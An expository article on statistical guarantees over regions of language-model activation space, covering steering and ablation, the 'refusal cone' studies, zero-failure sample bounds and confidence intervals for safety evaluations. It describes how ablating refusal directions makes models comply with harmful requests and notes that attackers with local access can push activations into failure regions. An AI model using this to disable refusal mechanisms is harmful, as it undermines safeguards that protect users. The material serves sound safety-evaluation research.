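# Sample-based guarantees that a property holds over a region of activation space

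## What does it mean for a property to hold over a region of activation space?

A language model computes with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. It first cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. A stack of layers, often several dozen, then updates these vectors in turn, and the model uses the final vector at each position to compute a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the vector at a given layer and token position. In large models it has thousands of coordinates, and activation space is the space of all vectors with that many coordinates.

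Safety researchers often make claims about whole regions of activation space. They may claim that every direction in some set controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, or that a classifier flags every activation in some box as harmful. Such a region contains infinitely many points, but researchers can test only finitely many. What the tests establish depends first on whether the claim is that no point in the region fails or that only a small fraction do.

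### Activations and interventions

A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not overwrite it. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write the update as

$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l} + m_t^{l},$$

where $t$ is the token position and $l$ the layer. The term $a$ comes from the attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and $m$ comes from a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. The running sum is the residual stream. Later layers all work from this sum, so a change to it at one layer can alter everything downstream, including the text that comes out.

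That makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene. The simplest intervention, steering, replaces an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a fixed vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, take $v$ to be the average activation on prompts where the model shows some behaviour minus the average on prompts where it does not. Ablation removes an activation's component along a direction. Capping changes an activation only if its projection on a direction passes a set limit. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction that tracks how far a model is acting as its usual assistant character, and raised any projection on it that fell below a floor $\tau$. With the best settings, this cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without hurting performance on their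 capability benchmarks.

For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and the direction is $(1, 0)$, then steering with $\alpha = 2$ gives $(5, 4)$, ablation gives $(0, 4)$, and capping with $\tau = 4$ gives $(4, 4)$.

### Why vectors and not text

A model's behaviour is hard to verify over a region of texts because text has no natural notion of a small neighbourhood. Neural network verification was first developed on images, where "all images within this distance" is a sensible set because, as *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) points out, every point in the space is itself a valid image. Text, by contrast, is discrete, so nothing lies a hundredth of the way from "safe" to "unsafe", and changing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) describes defining a tractable and meaningful neighbourhood in token space as an open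 problem. It therefore works in the space of a classifier's last hidden state, where inputs with similar meanings tend to lie close together.

Failures are also easier to search for in vectors than in text. A gradient shows which small change to a vector would raise the score fastest. Gradient-based attacks cannot run directly on text because tokenization is not differentiable, as *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) notes.

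A guarantee over a region of activation space is about vectors, and how much it implies about texts is a separate question. Usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region correspond to any valid sentence, a problem Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) makes the related argument that a random steering vector almost surely pushes an activation to a point that no prompt produces.

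### Kinds of region

Researchers use a handful of shapes for the region $R$.

- A ball is the set of all points within some distance of a given activation. The ball of radius 1 around $(3, 4)$ contains $(3.5, 4.5)$ but not $(4, 5)$. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) has a full-sized case: perturbations of length under 6.0, added to the residual stream at the embedding and at layers 8, 16 and 24. The training method there, latent adversarial training, searches the ball for the most harmful perturbation and then trains the model to behave well in spite of it.
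- A box allows each coordinate its own range, such as $2 \le h_1 \le 5$ and $0 \le h_2 \le 1$. Kezins and colleagues drew boxes around the activations of known harmful prompts. Nelson Elhage, on the blog Made of Bugs, warns against expecting single coordinates of a residual-stream vector to mean anything, so there is little reason to line a box up with them. Kezins and colleagues rotated theirs to the main axes of the data, which gives a tighter fit.
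- A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and capping forces activations into one. Several half-spaces together cut out a polytope. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) the safe set is a polytope in a model's feature space, and a state counts as safe only if it satisfies every one of the linear inequalities.
- A cone is the set of non-negative combinations of some basis directions. With the basis $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ it is the upper right quarter of the plane, and its two edges, or extreme rays, are the basis directions themselves. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for cones in which every direction controls refusal. They call such a set a concept cone.
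- A high-density set comes from fitting a probability distribution to recorded activations and keeping the part where they are common. Vogels and colleagues measure how far an activation lies from the average in units of the data's own spread (the Mahalanobis distance), and count it as in-distribution if that distance is below the 95th percentile. For a standard bell curve in one dimension, the rule keeps roughly the interval from −2 to 2.

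### The score and the two claims

To check whether a property holds at a point, we need to express it as a number. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses a function $s$ and counts the property as violated when $s \ge 0$. For an image classifier, $s$ is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the same definition. Webb and colleagues wrote about network inputs, but the definition also works for an activation $h$. Suppose a harm classifier computes a probability $p(h)$ and raises an alarm when it is above 0.5. Over a region of harmful activations, the natural score is $s(h) = 0.5 - p(h)$, which is at least zero exactly when the classifier doesn't raise the alarm.

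The universal claim is that no point of the region violates the property:

$$\text{for all } h \in R:\quad s(h) < 0.$$

A formal verifier tries to settle this claim by searching for a point with $s(h) \ge 0$. It proves the claim if it shows that no such point exists.

The other claim needs one more ingredient, a sampling distribution $\mu$ over $R$, which fixes how likely each part of the region is to supply a test point. The violation probability is then the share of the region, weighted by $\mu$, on which the property fails:

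$$V = \Pr_{h \sim \mu}\big(s(h) \ge 0\big) = \int_R \mathbf{1}[\,s(h) \ge 0\,]\; d\mu(h).$$

The measure claim is that $V \le \varepsilon$, where the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable violation probability. (Many robustness papers instead use $\varepsilon$ for the radius of a ball.) Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, distinguishes the two claims by whether they address the existence of a failing point or the proportion of points that fail.

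The measure claim can be true when the universal claim is false. Let $R$ be a square with sides of length 1, and let $\mu$ be uniform, so that equal areas are equally likely. Suppose that the property fails at every point of a small square in the top right corner, with sides of about 0.032, and holds everywhere else. The small square has an area of 0.001, so $V = 0.001$. With a tolerance of 0.01, the measure claim is true, but the universal claim is false, since the property fails throughout the small square and not just at a stray point.

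It is also realistic to assume that failures come in solid patches. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), moving one prompt's activation towards another's barely changed the output until the activation reached a boundary, where small steps changed the output a lot. The boundaries grew sharper with training and with model size. A region with a corner that crosses such a boundary would look much like the shaded square.

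The same drawing shows how much $V$ depends on $\mu$. If half of the test points come from the 0.1-by-0.1 square in that top right corner and the other half from the whole region, $V$ rises to about 0.05, because a tenth of the smaller square is shaded. The measure claim then fails at a tolerance of 0.01, even though the network, the square and the shading are unchanged. A value of $V$ is therefore almost meaningless without its $\mu$.

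Even $V = 0$ doesn't quite mean that the property holds at every point in the region, although Webb and colleagues treat it as the counterpart of a formally verified network. A uniform distribution over a square gives zero probability to any single point or edge, so the property could fail along an entire edge and $V$ would still be exactly zero.

Because the test points are random, a region with too many failures can still pass if the points happen to miss them. The confidence parameter $\beta$ is the probability that the sampling procedure certifies a region whose $V$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, as assessed before any points are drawn. The probability that a region is bad given that it has passed is a different quantity, because it also depends on how common bad regions are.

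Mu and Lim (2025) object in *Get Global Guarantees* that a finite sample cannot verify the measure claim itself, so the guarantee becomes a probability about a probability, with two parameters to justify. But merging the parameters would hide one of two risks, because $\varepsilon$ limits how much failure is acceptable and $\beta$ limits how often the test may wrongly give the guarantee.

### One failure refutes, many passes do not prove

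If the score is free of noise, a single point in $R$ with $s(h) \ge 0$ refutes the universal claim, but passing points alone never prove it. For any finite set of tested points, there is a smooth score function that is negative at all of them and positive elsewhere in $R$. That function would pass the same tests as one that is negative everywhere. Ruling it out requires outside knowledge of how the score can vary, such as a Lipschitz constant (an upper limit on how fast the score changes per unit of distance) or the fact that the score is linear.

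The same is true of more sophisticated testing. Kezins and colleagues write that red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, shows only "the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks possible". Mu and Lim point out that when an automated attack runs out of time, we have learned nothing about whether a failing point exists.

By contrast, one failure in a thousand draws does not refute the measure claim $V \le 0.01$, and a long run of passes supports it by an amount we can calculate.

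### Bad luck or an opponent

Which claim is more useful depends on where failures come from. Zhao associates the worst-case question with malicious settings and the proportion with benign ones, where it is enough to keep the risk under an acceptable threshold. If activations land in the failing corner only by accident, and $\mu$ describes those accidents well, $V = 0.001$ means one failure in a thousand, which may be tolerable. An attacker, however, does not draw from $\mu$. Someone who can run the model on their own machine can add any vector to the residual stream, and will choose one that causes a failure.

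*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on prompts that a model answered correctly until they were harmlessly reworded. Changing the output of one attention component along a chosen direction restored the right answer in 13 of 27 cases, while matched random directions restored it in none of 108 draws. The experiment measured repairs rather than violations, and 27 cases is a small sample, but the same geometry applies to violations too. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular one, with a typical cosine of about 1/64, so random draws can take a very long time to find something that a search finds quickly.

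### Regions that come from the data

We have assumed so far that $R$ is fixed before anyone draws a test point, but in practice researchers often fit it to data. Lu and colleagues set their floor $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of projections over 912,000 recorded responses. Kezins and colleagues set each side of their box to run from the smallest to the largest value among the harmful activations they had collected.

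Testing a region requires data that wasn't used to build it. A box built in this way around 9,900 activations contains all 9,900 by construction, which is no evidence that it will contain the next one. For a classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B, only 23% of the harmful activations that Kezins and colleagues had held back fell inside the box. A new point falls outside if it is out of range on any one of thousands of axes.

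*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applied the activation floor to other languages and found that thresholds calibrated on English do not transfer. More English data would not have fixed this, because the shift is between languages.

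## How was sampling used to show that a whole cone of directions controls refusal?

Chat models refuse many harmful requests. Wollschläger and colleagues argued that these models contain whole cones of directions in activation space, and that every direction in a cone controls refusal. Interpretability researchers had concluded by 2024 that only a single direction did. The region $R$ is therefore a set of directions, and as evidence the team tested 256 directions drawn at random from each cone. To test a direction, they removed it from the model's activations, or added it to them, and scored the text the model then wrote.

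### What every direction has to do

The definition requires monotonic scaling and surgical ablation. Monotonic scaling means that the model's probability of refusing should rise steadily as researchers add more of the direction and fall as they subtract it. Surgical ablation means that removing the direction should make the model answer harmful prompts it used to refuse, while its behaviour on harmless prompts stays normal.

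A cone is built on $N$ basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ that are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and each is perpendicular to all the others:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

Wollschläger and colleagues require every direction in the cone $\mathcal{R}_N$ to have the refusal properties. They rule out negative coefficients because these could introduce opposing effects, and they keep the basis vectors perpendicular so that the search doesn't return the same direction several times. With five basis vectors, the cone contains 1/32 of the directions in its five-dimensional subspace, and any two of its directions are at most 90 degrees apart.

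This is a universal claim. The project page at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) uses equally strong wording, captioning a drawing of a three-dimensional cone "All directions in the cone mediate refusal". *From Directions to Cones* (2025) uses the same construction for truthfulness and again assigns every direction in the cone to one concept.

### Drawing directions evenly

Ablation doesn't depend on a vector's length, so the sampling distribution $\mu$ only needs to cover directions. Wollschläger and colleagues draw $s$ uniformly from the part of the unit sphere in $N$ dimensions where all coordinates are non-negative, then set $r = s_1 b_1 + \dots + s_N b_N$. For example, $s = (0.6, 0.8)$ gives $r = 0.6\,b_1 + 0.8\,b_2$, which has length 1 because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. The basis is orthonormal, so the map from $s$ to $r$ preserves lengths and angles, and a uniform $s$ gives a uniform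 direction in the cone.

The paper avoids the more obvious scheme of drawing convex combinations, in which the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and rescaling each result to length 1, because it favours the basis vectors. In two dimensions, convex combinations fill the straight segment from $b_1$ to $b_2$. The middle of that segment is closer to the origin than the ends are, and the line from the origin meets it there at a right angle, so a short piece at the middle covers a wider range of angles than an equally short piece at either end. Evenly spaced points on the segment therefore become directions that are sparse in the middle and crowded near the basis vectors.

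If the weights are uniform, the density of directions at a basis vector is $N^{N/2}$ times the density at the centre of the cone, which is a factor of 2 in two dimensions and about 56 in five.

Uniform sampling is the natural choice for describing the cone as a whole, but it isn't the harshest test. Uniform samples rarely land near the cone's basis vectors, so if the cone fails mainly there, a scheme that samples more heavily near them will find more failures and give a higher $V$.

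### The edges

The researchers expected the edges of the cone to be weak. While fitting it, they penalised poor performance on random samples and, separately, on the basis vectors themselves. They report that the extra term made training more stable and raised the lower end of the scores, and they explain that the basis vectors are the cone's boundaries and so "tend to degrade first". This is plausible because a direction in the middle of the cone mixes all the basis vectors, so strong ones can make up for a weak one, while an edge has only one vector.

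The basis vectors are only part of the cone's boundary. A three-dimensional cone also has three flat faces, each made up of mixtures of two basis vectors. A five-dimensional cone has 25 faces of two, three or four dimensions. The extra term adds no weight to these faces, and a uniform draw has zero probability of landing exactly on one.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested the basis vectors, which are the cone's edges, individually when choosing a cone. After training, they searched the bases from the last 20 training steps for one in which every basis vector effectively controlled refusal. If there was none, they took the basis whose random samples did best. Any cone chosen by this fallback has at least one edge that failed their check, which by that standard is enough to refute the claim that every direction in the cone controls refusal. The final plots give no separate scores for the basis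 vectors, and the researchers don't identify the cones that needed the fallback.

### What the samples showed

The main test used Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and cones of up to five dimensions. For each cone, the researchers drew 256 directions. They removed each direction in turn and measured the attack success rate, which is how often the model complied with harmful requests. The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that they had not used for training, and another model judged the answers. The tested models always chose the most probable next token, so repeating a test should give the same text.

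For comparison, the directions that the authors trained one at a time had success rates between 53.5% and 80.3% on the same benchmark, depending on the model. Without any intervention, the rates were between 0.3% and 9.1%.

Boxplots show the results for cones, with a box marking the middle half of the scores and whiskers reaching towards the extremes. The paper concludes that every tested model has refusal cones of up to five dimensions. But in the Qwen 2.5 family, the lower end of the scores dropped markedly as the dimension grew, meaning that more of the sampled directions had low success rates. The drop was faster in smaller models. The paper suggests that larger models have more room for distinct refusal directions, since the residual stream has 5,120 coordinates in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest. That may be right, but the scores could also fall at high dimensions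 because the search gets harder as it has to fit more vectors.

Removing a direction to get answers to harmful requests tests only part of the definition. The evidence for the other parts is thinner:

| Required of every direction | Evidence from sampled directions |
|---|---|
| Removing it makes the model answer harmful requests | Success rates of 256 directions per cone, in all three model families |
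| Removing it leaves behaviour on harmless prompts normal | None reported; the benchmark comparisons use single trained directions |
| Adding more of it steadily raises the probability of refusal | Mean and standard deviation over 64 directions at each strength, for Gemma 2 2B only |

The average in the last row can hide failures. If 60 of 64 directions make refusal more likely as their strength grows and four make it less likely, the mean will probably still rise. The researchers also tested whether adding directions from the Qwen 2.5 cones induces refusal on harmless prompts. Inducing refusal was easier than removing it, and most directions worked even in high-dimensional cones, although the definition requires all of them to work.

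### The missing pass mark

Wollschläger and colleagues never set a minimum success rate for a direction to count as controlling refusal, so there is no way to tell whether Gemma 2 2B has a five-dimensional refusal cone. They report finding five-dimensional cones in every model they tested, but they also write that Gemma 2 2B's scores degrade significantly at dimension five, and they suggest that this model doesn't support a cone that large.

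It would be simple to add one. Let $a(r)$ be the success rate for direction $r$ and $\theta$ the pass mark. The score is then

$$s(r) = \theta - a(r),$$

and $V$ is the share of the cone, under uniform sampling, that fails to beat the pass mark.

Suppose that 256 success rates run from 35% to 80%, with 8 of them below 50% and 64 below 65%. The estimate of $V$ is about 3% if the pass mark $\theta$ is 50%, and 25% if it is 65%. The universal claim is false in both cases, because the sample contains failures. It isn't obvious what $\theta$ should be. A pass mark of 60% would disqualify even the single direction trained for the smallest Qwen model, which reached 53.5%, while 10% would be only just above the success rate of some models with no intervention. Researchers should choose $\theta$ before they see the scores, since otherwise they can set it just below the worst one.

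A measure claim would also need a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a confidence parameter $\beta$, and the paper gives neither. Even if 256 samples all passed, they would only support the claim that $V$ is below about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

The study set out to show that control over refusal isn't confined to one line in activation space, and high success rates across hundreds of directions are still good evidence for that. They are much better evidence that most directions in the cone work, with fewer working as the cone gains dimensions, than that all of them work.

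Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, reported the lowest score among the sampled directions, which is closer to what a universal claim needs. They fitted refusal cones of one to five dimensions in three models, but used a different score, which measures how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along a direction. By the third dimension, the sampled minimum was near zero in all three models. They also scored each basis vector separately. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first scored 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 across other languages, while the remaining four scored near or below zero in other languages. Since this score is computed from activations without changing the model's behaviour, it can't settle whether Wollschläger and colleagues were right about control. But scoring the basis vectors separately does show which edges of the cone are weak, which a boxplot of random draws doesn't.

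A pass threshold of 50% under one judge may also not be comparable with 50% under another. Winninger (2026) warns in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* that changing the judge's instructions can change its scores, and asks how to grade an answer that agrees to a dangerous request but gives harmless content.

### One direction or many?

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions that a subspace needs to control it reliably. Control should improve as the subspace grows to that size and then level off. They found that one dimension is enough to control refusals that come from safety training, which sounds like the opposite of the cone study's conclusion. Even five dimensions were not enough to control refusal in general, which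 includes cases such as a model turning down a question about nuclear fission because it has been told to refuse every request.

The claim that five dimensions are not enough has weaker support than the claim that one direction is enough, which a single working example can establish. Wang and colleagues tested two models, using three standard methods to build subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the subspace had little effect on general refusal. In Qwen2.5-3B it changed refusals, but at three and five dimensions it also made the text less coherent. A five-dimensional subspace built another way might still work.

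Wang and colleagues' result for safety refusals doesn't contradict the cone study. They look for the smallest subspace that still controls the behaviour when they act on all of it together, while Wollschläger and colleagues look for the largest set in which each direction works alone. One direction can be enough to control refusal even if many others would also work. Adding a useless direction to the subspace leaves its overall control roughly unchanged, but a cone with that direction as an edge fails Wollschläger and colleagues' test.

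For example, suppose a model refuses exactly when its activation's projection on one direction $c$ is above some threshold, so its steering dimensionality is one. Now choose five perpendicular basis vectors, all at the same angle to $c$. Each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with $c$, and every other direction in their cone has a higher one, so a large enough push along any direction in the cone causes a refusal. The cone of working directions is therefore five-dimensional, even though only one dimension controls refusal. The basis vectors, which form the cone's edges, are its weakest directions. They get weaker as the cone gains dimensions, since their cosine with $c$ is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.45 in five.

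The toy model can't explain everything, because it is harder to get an effect by removing a direction than by adding one. If an activation lies along $c$, removing a direction whose cosine with $c$ is 0.45 leaves 80% of it in place. Removing directions far from $c$ should therefore have little effect, but Wollschläger and colleagues found many that worked. This may be because the effect builds up through the layers. They showed that removing a direction perpendicular to the standard refusal direction also weakened the standard one in later layers, so perpendicular vectors need not correspond to separate mechanisms.

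They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, under which removing either of two directions must not change how strongly the other appears in the activations at any layer considered. Several refusal directions passed this test and still controlled refusal much better than random vectors, although success declined as they searched for more. This is stronger evidence for several mechanisms than the cones are, but it covers only a handful of individual directions, not the infinitely many between them.

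Other studies also found that many directions can produce the same behavior. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from safety objections to requests that were too vague to answer. The cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, and mainly changed the style of the refusal. Removing a direction was again more selective. Without the safety direction, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the time in the categories unrelated to safety. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many directions can also produce the same effect for five other traits in two models, and concludes that a steering effect doesn't show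 that a concept corresponds to one particular direction.

Winninger found that a single direction is enough to control safety refusals in the smaller Qwen 3 models, but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more.

Some of this variation may come from how developers train models to refuse. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different first tokens in the refusals from one to 16. At similar refusal rates, models trained on more varied openings had activation changes linked to refusal that spread over more dimensions, and removing a single direction suppressed fewer of their refusals. The number of dimensions therefore depends partly on the training data, and a cone measured in one model may not carry over to its next version.

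## What do N samples without a failure prove?

Suppose that researchers draw $N$ test points independently from $\mu$ and that all of them pass. If $V$ were greater than $\varepsilon$, each draw would have had a probability below $1-\varepsilon$ of passing, so a clean run of $N$ draws would have had a probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Once this number is no larger than $\beta$, the researchers can certify that $V \le \varepsilon$. Solving for $N$ gives the zero-failure bound:

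$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\ln\big(1/(1-\varepsilon)\big)}.$$

For a small tolerance, the denominator is almost exactly $\varepsilon$, and $\ln(1/\beta)$ is very close to 3 when $\beta = 0.05$. This gives the rule of three: after $N$ passes and no failures, $V$ is at most about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same bound to benchmarks of harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 requests in AdvBench, a public benchmark, its true rate of harmful answers could be as high as 0.57%.

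| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Clean samples needed, $\beta = 0.05$ | Clean samples needed, $\beta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 66 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 69,075 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 6,907,752 |

Raising the confidence takes fewer extra samples than shrinking the tolerance. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes about 2.3 times as many samples, but making the tolerance ten times smaller takes ten times as many.

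Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from each refusal cone. If none of a cone's directions had failed, the upper limit on its failure rate would have been 1.16%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would have required 2,995 directions without a failure.

A run without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, found no false alarms among 20 components. It reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, below the 20% tolerance set in advance.

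The zero-failure test also rejects many regions that meet the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1% and 299 samples, a region with $V = 0.5\%$ has only a 22% chance of passing. Even at $V = 0.1\%$, about a quarter of tests will reject the region.

Kaur also calculates how much a run without failures should lower the odds that failures are common. If 520 requests produce no harmful answers, the odds that the true failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14. The odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3, because a run without failures was likely at either rate.

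### The dimension of the space does not matter

The zero-failure bound depends on $N$, $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$, but not on the number of dimensions, because each draw gives only a pass or a fail, like a toss of a biased coin. So 299 draws without a failure support $V \le 1\%$ equally well for a two-dimensional cone and a ball in 4,096 dimensions.

N samples without a failure don't show where any failures are or how close they lie to points that passed. Suppose the property fails everywhere within 99% of the radius of a 4,096-dimensional ball centered on a recorded activation. Nearly all the ball's volume is in a thin outer shell, so a uniform draw lands in the failing part with probability $0.99^{4096}$, or about one in $10^{18}$. No feasible number of uniform draws would find a failure, even though the property fails at the recorded activation and at every point near it.

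The certificate also holds only for the $\mu$ that supplied the samples. Kaur points out that a set of inputs can have tiny probability under the test distribution but probability close to one in deployment. Unless we assume some relation between the two distributions, a test without failures puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment.

Independence matters too. Directions from a random number generator are independent, but activations recorded from text often aren't, since neighbouring tokens share a context. Kaur gives the standard correction for samples that come in groups of size $m$ with correlation $\rho$ inside each group:

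$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If 400 prompts each supply 25 activations and $\rho = 0.1$, the 10,000 activations give about as much information as 2,900 independent ones. Kaur treats this estimate as a rough guide and recommends computing the final interval with a statistical model of the grouping.

Adaptive search breaks independence altogether. By Kaur's count, an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each informed by the last, has run only one trial. The same applies to a gradient search through activation space. It may find failures much more effectively than random draws, but its number of steps can't be used as $N$.

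### When some samples fail

If $k$ of the $N$ samples fail, the Clopper-Pearson method still gives an exact upper limit for $V$. The limit is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{N-i} = \beta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the true violation probability is $p$. Any larger $p$ would make this probability less than $\beta$. With $k = 0$, the equation reduces to the zero-failure bound, $(1-p)^N = \beta$. For 256 samples and 95% confidence, the upper limit on $p$ is 1.16% with no failures, 1.84% with one and 5.6% with eight.

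Researchers can therefore plan a test that tolerates some failures, as long as they choose how many to allow before they start. To certify $V \le 1\%$ with 95% confidence, they need 299 samples if they allow no failures, 473 for one, 628 for two and 773 for three.

Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The two-sided 95% interval for the share of prompts with a harmful case is 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. The rate per response is more relevant because users receive responses, but the interval only covers the rate per prompt.

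Many researchers use a simpler interval based on the normal distribution. With an observed failure rate $\hat p = k/N$, the textbook 95% version is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}.$$

The CLT-based interval doesn't work when no sample fails, which is the case safety tests need it for. Then $\hat p = 0$ and the interval has no width, so 20 clean samples would appear to prove that $V$ is exactly zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) also reports errors in less extreme cases. In its simulated benchmarks with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

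Confidence intervals are much less reliable when a rare outcome dominates the average. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where such an outcome has a probability of one in 1,000. With 500 samples, nominal 95% intervals contained the true average about 39% of the time. That is roughly the chance of seeing the rare outcome at all, and whenever it was missing from the sample, the interval excluded the true average.

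The two teams disagree about the best replacement. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval (a better normal approximation) or a Bayesian interval, because Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. Budde and colleagues call the Wilson interval unsound because it reaches its stated confidence only on average over possible values of $V$. For certifying that failures are rare, Budde and colleagues have the better case, though the difference can be small. After 256 samples without a failure, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit is 1.05%. If $V$ is 1.1%, 256 samples will contain no failures 5.9% of the time, so the limit is too low slightly more often than the allowed 5%.

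Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, make bolder use of the normal distribution by fitting it to the scores themselves. If the sampled scores average five standard deviations below zero, a normal curve implies that about one point in 3.5 million violates the property, even if no sample came close. They argue that scores in a small ball are roughly normal because many small changes add up. But the estimate depends on the shape of the tail, where there are no samples to check it. They too doubt its accuracy when failures are extremely rare.

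### The worst score in the sample

So far each sample has only passed or failed, which throws away how well it did. A result from 1997 by Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, which Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2015) restate in *Randomized methods for design of uncertain systems*, uses the scores. Let $\gamma$ be the highest score among $N$ samples, so the one closest to a violation or furthest into it. If $N$ satisfies the zero-failure bound, then with confidence $1-\beta$,

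$$\Pr_{h\sim\mu}\big(s(h) > \gamma\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

At most a share $\varepsilon$ of the region scores worse than the worst sample. This bounds a quantile of the scores, but it doesn't limit how bad the scores in that share can be.

The refusal cones had no pass mark, so the lowest sampled success rate could have served as the threshold. If the lowest rate among 256 sampled directions was 35%, then with 95% confidence at most 1.16% of the cone has a rate below 35%. This bound is valid even though the 35% came from the same samples. Researchers still need to decide whether a 35% success rate counts as controlling refusal.

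A single outlier can make the highest (worst) sampled score useless as a limit, so it may be better to use the second-highest or a lower one. *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, part of VeriVITAL's documentation for the neural network verification tool NNV3, gives an example with 100,000 samples. With more than 99.95% confidence, over 99.99% of new draws will score below the second-highest sampled score. Using the highest score would raise the confidence further but usually give a looser limit.

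### Estimating a probability or testing a claim

Computer scientists have studied the same problem since the early 2000s under the name statistical model checking. Younes and Simmons were among those who introduced it for systems with too many states to analyse exhaustively. The method simulates a random system many times, checks whether each run satisfies a property, and draws a statistical conclusion about the probability that a run does. For a region of activation space, one run means drawing a point from $\mu$ and computing its score.

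Researchers can use the runs to estimate $V$ or to test whether it is below a threshold. Estimating $V$ to a fixed precision, whatever its value, takes many samples. Budde and colleagues calculate that an interval of plus or minus one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 18,445 samples with the widely used Okamoto bound and at most 9,701 with the Clopper-Pearson method. Both are far more than the 299 samples without a failure that certify $V \le 1\%$, because certifying that bound doesn't require distinguishing a $V$ of 50% from one of 51%.

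A hypothesis test only has to decide whether the region passes or fails. No test can reliably separate $V = 0.999\%$ from $V = 1.001\%$, so *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes a compromise called an indifference region. Researchers pick two values, $v_0 < v_1$. The region should pass if $V \le v_0$ and fail if $V \ge v_1$. If $V$ is in between, they accept either verdict.

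Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test does this without fixing the number of samples. After $m$ draws with $d$ failures, it compares how likely the results are under the two values:

$$L = \frac{v_1^{\,d}\,(1-v_1)^{m-d}}{v_0^{\,d}\,(1-v_0)^{m-d}}.$$

Let $\alpha$ be the acceptable probability of rejecting a good region. The test rejects the region when $L$ reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, certifies it when $L$ falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, and otherwise draws another sample.

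With $v_0 = 0.1\%$, $v_1 = 1\%$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, each passing draw multiplies $L$ by about 0.991, and each failing draw multiplies it by 10. Without failures, the test certifies the region after 326 draws. One failure delays certification to draw 581, and two failures in the first 185 draws lead to rejection. A region with $V = 0.1\%$ passes more than 97% of the time, compared with 74% for the zero-failure test with 299 samples. Passing still supports only the claim that $V$ is below 1%, since a region with $V$ anywhere between 0.1% and 1% could also have passed.

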